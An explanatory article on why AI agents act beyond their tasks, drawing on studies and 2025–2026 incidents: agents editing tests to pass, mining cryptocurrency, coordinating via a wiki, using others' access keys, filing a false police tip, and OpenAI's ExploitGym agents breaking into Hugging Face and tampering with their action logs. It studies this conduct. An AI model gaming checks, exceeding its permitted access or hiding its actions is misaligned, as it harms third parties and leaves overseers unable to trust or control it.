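# Why AI agents do things nobody asked for: reward-seeking, idle activity, hidden goals and the problem of inferring motives

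## What does it mean to ask why an AI agent did something?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and look for security flaws, often with nobody watching each step. In 2025 and 2026, people who ran such agents reported cases of agents doing things that no task called for. Researchers disagree about the reasons, and also about what would count as a reason.

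A case from a coding test shows much of the difficulty in asking why an agent did something. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from existing collections and altered their tests, the short programs that check code, so that no correct solution could pass. One altered test was wrong about how Python copies a certain object. The instructions forbade, in capital letters, any change to the tests and told the agent to stop if it found a faulty one. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, changed the test to require the opposite and left a comment explaining why the original requirement made no sense in Python. The agent was right about the error, which the researchers had planted, but it broke its instructions by changing the test.

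The answers to "why" do not all address the same question. An engineer might point to the circumstances, in which the task had no legitimate solution and the agent was told each time a submission failed. (Across the models tested, allowing repeated submissions raised the cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%.) Someone who trains models might point to history, and suppose that earlier training had strengthened whatever made tests pass. The agent's comment offers a justification. Another question is what the edit was for. Perhaps the agent expected a pass to count as success, or thought it was correcting a mistake on the user's behalf. Perhaps the edit had no further purpose, because changing a failing test had become routine. The circumstances and the history are compatible with each of these explanations, and the dispute over agents' motives is about which of them to believe.

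### How developers make an agent

Developers build an agent in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to imitate human text, which gives it a working grasp of human concepts and the roles people play. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. The grader may be a program, such as a set of tests, or another AI model, and its score is called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Its designers want a tidy kitchen, but training depends only on the reward. If dropping the mug into the sink from a height scored as well as setting it down, training would strengthen dropping too.

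Developers also train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, suggests that coding evaluations probably resemble the score-driven part of training more than the part that teaches models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also notes that a model receives no reward for its score in an outside evaluation, so cheating there is evidence of what the model learned during training, when scores did change it.

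An episode is the stretch of activity that shares one reward, which need not be the same as one continuous run. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a model that does some work and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it. The work and the checking are two episodes, so an agent that cared only about its present reward would have no reason to protect the earlier work while checking it. A budget is the amount of text, computing or time an agent may use before its run ends.

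The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working out what to do. The writer Venkatesh Rao points out in the newsletter Contraptions that most of the model's computation never appears in the trace, but that the text becomes input to the model's later steps and can influence them. To test for this influence, Rao proposes changing the text, holding other conditions roughly fixed, and seeing whether the agent's later actions change.

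### What a motivation is

A motivation is a tendency to favour actions that the agent expects to lead to a particular result. Observers attribute motivations to an agent because doing so helps them predict its behaviour. This approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) applies it to language models. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief lets us predict what it does. Programmers take this stance without noticing. For example, a programmer who concludes that a model "thinks" the project uses a different packaging tool knows at once what to add to the prompt.

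This definition does not imply that the model is conscious or has a desire stored somewhere inside it. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves away to open a line for another. An opponent can rely on this pattern, but the program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one results from its general search through possible moves.

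*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) expresses this idea mathematically. It scores a system by how much better an observer predicts its choices after assuming that it pursues a given goal. In the paper's example, cheese is placed at random to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer with no theory gives each direction a probability of one half, and the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after cheese, and picks the level of reliability that best fits its behaviour, gets −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose choices cannot affect the outcome being considered.

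The score depends only on the choices, so a mouse with a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would get the same 0.69 as a mouse that planned its route. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a motivation from a habit, which is a response to a cue that tends to persist when it no longer brings about the result. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door, gets let out and plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. METR saw something similar in many runs of one programming task, where the AI agent assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers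 did not intend) because it looked like a leftover from training.

Opinion leans towards seeing test-editing as a habit, but the question is not settled. Smith and colleagues think that models that learn to modify tests in training are probably acting on something like a reflex. *Fitness-Seekers* likewise classes hard-coding answers for faulty tests as a rote pattern. But a later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, lists hard-coding answers among the signs that current models' misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly looks aimed at performing well in training and evaluation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists a reward hack that is harder to call a reflex, in which agents keep or change code because of what they expect the grader to do rather than what they found while debugging.

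A motivation is also different from an instruction. An agent can read an instruction, restate it correctly and act against it. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, ten times whether its plan to cheat on a programming task followed the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Wording mattered much more in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, where every prompt forbade changes to the tests. Under the looser prompts, o3 and GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, cheated on more than 85% of one set of impossible problems. A stricter prompt that told them to stop and explain any faulty test cut the rate to 33% for o3 and 1% for GPT-5. The stricter prompt may have given the models an acceptable way to finish without passing, or it may have changed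 what they expected the grader to reward, and the rates are consistent with both explanations.

Finally, capability is what an agent can do if it tries. Older game-playing systems could score points in ways their designers never intended, and lack of understanding was a fair explanation because those systems had no notion of what the designers wanted. Lack of understanding does not explain o3's ten answers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work showing that how far a language model uses its abilities towards a goal can be measured separately from how well it performs.

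### Four kinds of unexpected activity

Before settling on a motive, an observer can sort what an agent did by its relation to the task.

- Overreach is the use of unauthorised means to complete the assigned task, as when the agent rewrote a test in order to pass it.
- Surplus activity is work during a task that does not help the agent's own task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents.
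- Unrelated activity has no visible link to the task: an agent that should be repairing a program mines cryptocurrency.
- Idle activity is what an agent does when it has no task or has finished it, such as starting a writing project that nobody requested.

Overreach is weak evidence that an agent has an aim of its own. Money, passwords, computing power and wider access are useful for almost any task, so an agent that wanted only to finish its work and paid little attention to limits would be about as likely to collect them as one that wanted them independently of its task.

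For this reason, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures power-seeking in two ways. In the first test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about situations with no obvious task to complete, and the share of power-seeking answers is taken as a measure of its preference for power for its own sake. In the second, the model acts as an agent with a task, and the researchers look for power-seeking as a step towards completing it. The first test removes the task as a confounder, but answering a questionnaire is very different from acting.

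Activity that the task does not explain is more informative, but observers still need to compare possible explanations for it. An agent that helps its neighbours to its own detriment may simply have learned teamwork. Judging whether the task explains an activity also depends on how much the observer can see. Work that looks unrelated to the task may turn out to be a roundabout attempt at it once the observer reads the trace.

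### The charge of treating software as human

Critics object that talk of motives treats software as human. They have a strong case when the talk is of feelings, because writing that an agent was frustrated or excited goes beyond the evidence, and a predictive definition does not justify it. Rao's essay in Contraptions, which he wrote with AI assistance, raises a different worry about the incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

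Rao compares the agents to James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, whose daydreams begin with something real and go far beyond it. The agents had read a paper about their test and inferred that the grader would check how they had obtained each answer, which it did not. They built on this guess with a shared story in which some agents were "poisoned", and with large projects to disguise what they had done. Rao argues that commentators then embellished the agents' words in the same way, describing a message board as a civilisation. Acting successfully on a story doesn't show that the story is true. In Isaac Asimov's "Reason", a robot runs a power station perfectly in the service of a religion it has invented. Rao accepts that the agents planned and, to some degree, organised themselves, but says it "has not been demonstrated" that they invented a final goal of their own.

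Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, answered the charge of anthropomorphism in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Cotra conceded that the agents' drives are alien in many ways, but argued that imitating human text gave them human concepts and that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to produce software that pursues goals creatively. The agents held several hypotheses about how the grader worked, set traps to learn more about it, and had plans and backup plans for fooling it. Dwarkesh Patel contrasted this planning with a tic, like a smoker's habit of stepping outside. Cotra thinks both were present. Training seems to have directly strengthened some parts of the plan, such as using a message board, but it cannot have strengthened the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training.

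Cotra has the stronger argument about prediction, and Rao's own main example supports it. Within hours the agents could produce correct answers that the real grader would have accepted, but they kept working for days. This is easy to predict if they had a goal of passing and a false belief about the check, whereas nobody could predict it from how the grader actually worked. A tic would explain why agents kept returning to the message board, but not why they drew up a new plan when an old one failed. Yet this evidence supports only a goal close to the task the agents had been given, so it doesn't resolve Rao's doubt about independent goals.

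Explanations of what goals agents pursue, if any, fall into four families. The reward-seeking account holds that agents choose actions because they expect a grader to score those actions highly. Accounts based on habit and role hold that agents carry over behavior they learned in training or pick it up from the agents around them. Low-demand accounts hold that agents fill the time when they have capacity to spare, because they have no task, have finished it or cannot proceed with it, or have a large budget left over. Finally, some researchers take seriously the possibility that agents have unknown goals, which shape their behavior although nobody has identified them, whether or not the agents conceal them.

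## What have agents done that nobody asked them to do?

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

One of the few reported cases of unrelated activity comes from the training of ROME, an open-source coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about engineering and describes the incident in a few paragraphs of a section on safety data.

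The AI agent ROME learned software tasks, such as repairing a program or working at a command line, by reinforcement learning. Each attempt took place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins through large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.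 In the instance that struck the team most, the agent opened a connection from a company server to an outside address.

According to the team, none of this was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks. The mining took graphics processors away from training and made training more expensive.

The team does not reproduce any of the logs or the agent's reasoning. It also does not say which tasks the agent was working on, how many episodes included mining, how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins.

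The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which combines two different explanations. An instrumental action is a means to a further end, whereas a side effect serves no end. If the mining was instrumental, ROME was gathering resources for some later use. The team reports no evidence that the agent sent coins to an account it could use or planned to spend them, either of which would make this explanation persuasive. It is also unclear how the coins would have helped an agent whose reward depended on finishing a software task within the episode.

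Random exploration is a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning needs variety, so the agent attempts tasks many times, with some randomness in what it does. Over a very large number of attempts, some will include strange actions. The team trained ROME on about a million code repositories and took further tasks from command-line sessions that developers had posted on forums, so it could probably produce the commands for mining without having any use for money. The timing also fits. If training had been strengthening the behaviour, the violations should have become more frequent, but the team found no clear pattern over time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the same unusual activity appearing in several runs, although a model that has learned a routine may repeat it whenever the circumstances are similar.

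The team may also have blamed the agent for something that other software did. Coding agents download and run a lot of code written by other people, and the team lists malicious files and vulnerable packages among the hazards of existing projects. If the agent had installed a package with a hidden miner inside, the logs would show the agent starting a step that led to the traffic, which is close to how the team words its finding. The matching timestamps make an unconnected intruder unlikely, but they do not rule out an infected package. However, the team states outright that the agent diverted processors to mining, and it may have seen more in the logs than it published.

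Exploration or a learned routine is the better explanation given what the team has published, because it fits the irregular pattern and does not assume a goal for which there is no other evidence. But the evidence for all three explanations is thin, and reading a page of the agent's reasoning or learning where the coins went could change this judgement.

### Answers on a German wiki

Much more material survives from a case in May and June 2026, when agents from OpenAI left about 18,000 messages on public wikis. Most were on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had almost fallen out of use. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent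 activity. They published the messages and a preliminary analysis at collusion.wiki. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards.

The agents had to look up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. In one example, the agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. It then waited 43 and a half minutes, during which it could search and run experiments but did not know the next question. The later questions allowed very little time, in one case 65 seconds, so an agent that knew them in advance could use the long wait to find the answers. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, but the agents had no permitted way to share information because they were supposed to be able to read the internet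 but not write to it.

The agents found a way to write to the wiki. From 24 May they posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to address one another directly, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and exchanging advice on getting past their restrictions. They also stored parts of a large American education dataset on the wiki. When a moderator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup copy and told the others where to find it. Von Arx and Slade Byrd counted more than 3,700 names that agents had given themselves. They believe OpenAI employees first visited the site on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July.

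Von Arx and Slade Byrd could read what the agents posted but not their reasoning traces, which OpenAI holds. They do not know whether the task was part of training or a test. Still, the messages suggest that the agents' motive was closely tied to the task. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the agents were so keen to collaborate because of the time limit. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who read some of the messages, told Reuters that they resembled an underground network bent on completing a mission, though the mission here was to answer the questions.

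The time limit explains very well why an agent would read the wiki, but less well why it would write there, since an agent gained nothing directly by posting an answer it had already used. It may have expected help with a later round in return, or it may have copied what it saw other agents doing. The long waits also gave agents time to post. Taking other agents' answers is overreach, while supplying answers that only later agents could use is surplus activity. OpenAI says the wiki messages had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. METR found that the attack involved a separate message board with about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

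### The question about Chengdu Zoo

Within hours of the news about the wiki, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent searching the web for the names and phrases that the wiki agents used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers that by early September had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

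In October the group reported on agents unconnected to OpenAI that ran on servers belonging to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and made repeated requests to Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. The researchers noticed them in the public records of a web-scanning service. According to TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026), a typical question was which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. In other runs, the agents asked about parks, museums and hospitals.

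When Amap blocked ordinary automated requests, the agents tried other methods, a few of them with access keys that belonged to other organisations. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, most of which failed, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that in one successful attempt, an agent obtained figures showing 71% of the zoo's visitors at the north gate, 23% at the east gate and 6% at the south-east gate. The researchers could not establish whether any agent read its result or finished its task. Tencent said that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Swarmchasers also found no sign that the agents communicated, so it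 called them a fleet, meaning many agents doing the same kind of work in parallel.

After the group published its preliminary findings, some of the agents began using the word "fleet", apparently because they had read the report. The researchers then added a passage to the report, visible to programs but not to most human readers, inviting the agents to write to an inbox. About ten messages arrived by the next day. At the researchers' invitation, Dylan Freedman, a New York Times reporter, asked the agents who they were and what their motives were. About an hour later, a reply came in Chinese. The sender described itself as a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude, that a user had asked a factual question about what Amap displayed for a tourist site. It denied taking part in any coordinated action. Freedman's account appears in Spanish as Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de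 agentes de IA* (2026).

Some of this was probably wrong. The researchers compared writing styles and concluded that the agents were unlikely to be Claude. They think Tencent had probably given its agents the instructions from Anthropic's programming software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. It is less likely that the model had learned from text Claude wrote. If Tencent's statement is right, the "user" was an evaluation. But what the agents told the researchers about which services they had tried to use matched what the researchers had observed. The agent that replied to Freedman may therefore have misidentified itself while describing its actions accurately.

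The mundane motive is believable here, even without relying on the agent's word, because its attempts were aimed at the data that the questions asked for. TechRadar adds that if a question can only be answered with data from Amap, and the agent has no legitimate way through Amap's defences, breaking the rules is almost the only way to get a correct answer. This resembles the impossible coding tests, in which the agent should have stopped and reported the problem. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers, told a Bloomberg columnist, in a piece carried by Mint, that if someone asks an agent for a bank balance and forgets to supply the login details, the agent should not hack into the bank.

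### Open-ended assignments

It is harder to tell when an agent has gone too far if its assignment is broad than if it has a definite task, such as naming a zoo entrance. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* lists the limits Anthropic had set: the agent was not allowed to open or use an account, buy anything, give out personal details or submit anything "destructive". These limits did not bar it from sending in a form. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.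 The police found it marked as spam and said it had never reached investigators.

Nobody asked for a false tip, but Anthropic did ask the agent to think of something to do on the page and do it. Filling in the form was an obvious choice, and the text is vague enough to fit almost any case on the site. No evidence has emerged that the agent was trying to mislead the police. It overreached if "destructive" covers a false report to a murder inquiry. Most people would say it does, though a model producing sample text for a form may not have checked whether it did.

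An agent called ColonistOne had still more freedom. In February 2026, software developer Jack Parnell gave it the job of marketing TheColony.ai, a social network for AI agents. The agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, has its own email address and keeps notes from one session to the next. Between 1 June and 3 September it sent 2,150 emails. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, about 50 offered stories to journalists, which is normal marketing. Almost all the others went to researchers in fields such as ecology and philosophy. Each began with something that had gone wrong in the agent's own work. It then asked whether the agent had reinvented a result already known in the recipient's field and, if not, what the agent should read.

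About 60 researchers replied. Some were angry, and one professor complained to Parnell. The agent then wrote to the professor to criticise escalating the matter that way. Parnell called the letters "rather unexpected", but they were not overreach, because Parnell had chosen not to stop the agent from emailing so that it would have creative freedom. ColonistOne told the newspaper, which had emailed it questions, that it had wanted people who knew more than it did to correct it.

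Other explanations are at least as plausible. The letters introduced ColonistOne to some two thousand strangers, so they may have been a form of promotion, although it says they sold nothing. Its notes may have kept the practice going by constantly reminding it to look for errors and learn from them. Most of the roughly 460 notes are rules drawn from its own mistakes. The job may also have contributed, because marketing a website always leaves room for another project.

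Little more can be learned now, because the system deletes each session's detailed logs after 30 days. When asked why the letters ended in September, ColonistOne replied that its notes contained no decision to stop and no instruction from Parnell to do so. Its stated reason for writing them may also be something it pieced together from its notes. The model's identity is not entirely certain either, because the system switches to an older model when the main one refuses a request, and that older model took about 4% of the logged steps between late July and late September.

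Other agents write to academics for reasons that are easier to trace. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and ethics at New York University, received more than 50 messages in one week from agents on a platform called iLands, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Users of iLands create AI characters with their own objectives and assets, and the characters can earn tokens by selling services. That design gives the agents a reason to look for customers, though a co-founder said the company had not expected them to seek research collaborations. Parnell has not described giving ColonistOne any comparable objective. Apart from ROME's mining, ColonistOne's letters come closest in these cases to activity unrelated to an agent's task, but only if marketing is defined fairly narrowly.

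### The incident counts

Individual cases cannot show how often agents do such things. Two organisations keep counts, but their figures depend heavily on where each one looks.

METR has collected 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. It gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of agents used inside AI companies in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and it adds new ones as it finds them. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), 18 came from METR's own tests, which had produced more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Staff picked the 18 as the most interesting from a quick review of cheating attempts. Companies passed on two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from the reports that Anthropic publishes with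 its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This imbalance probably reflects which company publishes detailed accounts more than whose agents misbehave most.

METR leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done). It found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, so it cannot rule out much more serious incidents that they missed or did not disclose.

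The Loss of Control Observatory had counted far more incidents, over 1,600 in 2026 by late August, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). More than 300 were in July, almost twice as many as in June. The Centre for Long Term Resilience runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The observatory counts cases with clear evidence that suggests scheming or behaviour related to scheming. Some of the misconduct is fairly minor. In one entry, the personal agent of a gym member in Australia removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place.

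The observatory relies on people posting about incidents on X, and most of this year's posts came from software developers describing their work. It counts an incident only if someone notices it, thinks it significant and posts about it, so it reasonably concludes that it misses many cases. This also makes the rise in July hard to interpret. Agents may have behaved worse, but more people may also have been using them, and the attack on Hugging Face that month may have made users more likely to report what they saw. The figure of 1,600 can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows the total number of runs.

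Most of the individual cases are overreach, and so is most of the behaviour that organisations describe when they report on the wider set. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic's report on the police tip describes most of the behaviour it covers as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The wiki agents and the Tencent agents fit that description. In METR's 18 test incidents, agents cheated on an assigned task, and even the agent that tampered with the gym's waiting list was trying to get its user into a class.

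Activity with no visible link to a task is rare in this material, and the evidence for it is poor. ROME's developers have not published their logs, and ColonistOne's logs no longer exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for outside investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and search the training data for whatever encouraged the behaviour. Nobody has published such an investigation of ROME or ColonistOne.

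Such cases may also seem rare partly because people look for broken rules and harm. Both counts include only incidents that conflicted with what the user wanted. ROME's mining was discovered because it set off a firewall, and ColonistOne became known because it wrote to about two thousand people. An agent that finished its work and then spent an hour on a harmless project of its own would probably have gone unnoticed.

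## What were the agents that attacked Hugging Face trying to achieve?

Researchers know far more about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 than about ROME's mining or ColonistOne's letters, because OpenAI let outsiders read what the agents wrote while they worked. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them the contents of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning trace. They published their report on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own technical report. The two reports agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

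The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each one received a program with a known flaw and had to use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

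About 1,200 agents nevertheless came to share the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI, Hugging Face and others, and tampered with the records of their own actions.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. A program can have a flaw that nobody can exploit, and ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible for this reason. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible, but an agent working on one would have had similar reasons to look for another way.

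Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested that they could work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. Within about four hours, an agent whose own task was solvable had confirmed that the method gave the right flag, which would have been enough for the real grader.

The agents held back because they mistakenly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. The belief was reasonable, since their instructions said that other approaches would fail and the paper describing ExploitGym mentioned such a check. The agents also inferred that the grader would look for where the flag first appeared in the record of their actions. An agent that had already seen a worked-out flag therefore called itself "poisoned", meaning that it expected to fail even if it later produced a convincing solution. Most of the large projects on the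 board were attempts to make an impossible task look solved or to remove evidence of earlier cheating.

In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility that a test about hacking might itself encourage hacking. Cotra replied that the investigators had found no particular evidence for this, and that the impossibility of the tasks was much more clearly important. She mentioned a biology task in which OpenAI had failed to provide a working version of a tool the agent needed, and that agent also broke out of its sandbox and cheated.

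OpenAI's technical report describes two blocked tasks from May that were unrelated to hacking. Cotra may have had one of them in mind. In one, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet. In the other, an agent needed a missing file from a protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

The counts from ExploitGym also support Cotra's view. All 898 tasks were about hacking, but the agents on the board mostly discussed the ones that nobody had solved. Neither comparison shows how much the hacking theme contributed to the breakouts. Measuring that would require rerunning the test with impossible tasks on other subjects and comparing how often agents broke out. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it even to its own researchers.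 Cotra also accepts that the subject of the test influenced the route the agents took. An agent that has to attack real software has an obvious reason to look for information about it online, and this search led agents to the message board.

Impossible tasks were not a sufficient cause either. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into outside systems while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments with the same kind of tasks, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

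### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been finding out what it could do. OpenAI's report in August still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents were trying to learn how the grader worked.

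They based this partly on a sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and tagged the reasons each agent gave for joining. An agent could receive several tags.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
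| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target (the program the agent had to attack) | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The average agent had between three and four tags, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the two most common tags, so the disagreement with OpenAI can't be settled from the tags alone. The analysis agents also picked a primary motive for each agent. For about 60% it was understanding the grader or getting its code, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' runs. Even these categories overlap, because an agent might want the record of an earlier run either to copy a solution or to see what kind of cheating the grader had let through.

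The agents' ability to produce the correct flag for any task is better evidence, because it meant they did not need to steal one. Many were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to copy. The hunt for Hugging Face credentials began when the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on the site containing another model's runs on a similar test. According to Cotra, the agents were interested in how the grader had judged those runs.

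One of the board's main coordinators hoped instead that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs the agents were supposed to attack, in which case they could perhaps swap in easier ones. The coordinator sent agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it then seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends shortly afterwards. This is what one would expect if it wanted access to Hugging Face only as a means of passing, since an agent that valued the access for itself would have had no reason to stop.

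Wijk and colleagues therefore have the better explanation of how the attack started, but it explains less well why so many agents joined. Of 533 agents already established on the board, about 20% were taking part before one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's internal files. Within hours, over 90% were. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new even if they held nothing on its task, and that it had enough budget to help others. Patel compared the latecomers to people who come across a riot and join in, and Cotra agreed that the comparison partly fit.

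The sample probably exaggerates this tendency because it contains only agents that joined once the attack was visibly succeeding. The agents that had begun looking for credentials two days earlier may have had more definite plans.

The 66 agents that were tagged as wanting infrastructure or credentials may look power-seeking, but the tag is weak evidence of any aim beyond the test, because resources such as better internet access helped all their cheating projects at once. Cotra finds it worrying, however, that they collected general-purpose resources without a specific plan for using them.

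The numbers in the table are also less reliable than they look, because the investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned them, had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

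A charitable reader might well describe an attempt to steal answers as curiosity about the grader, and the dispute is over which of the two it was. The 60% figure should therefore carry less weight than the fact that the agents already had their flags, which does not depend on how Sol interpreted the agents' reasons.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent that cared only about passing its own task would not have done some of the work on the board. Agents usually shared what they had found with no clear benefit to themselves. Explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help, were a very small minority. The investigators noticed no free-riding, although an agent could easily have collected other agents' discoveries and contributed nothing.

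Progress on the larger projects often depended on experiments that could ruin the run of the agent doing them. Some could crash the run or permanently disable the program that the agent had to attack. Others produced information about the grader only after the agent had submitted its work, when its run was over and it could no longer use the information. One agent, considering what would happen if its own attempt succeeded, noted that the "board helps others but we don't need", and decided to set up the experiment anyway.

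Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little of their budget left. One agent accepted a test that might end its run and said it would report back, but it never did. Its transcript stops right after the test. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew more concerned, and they finally warned everyone not to repeat the test.

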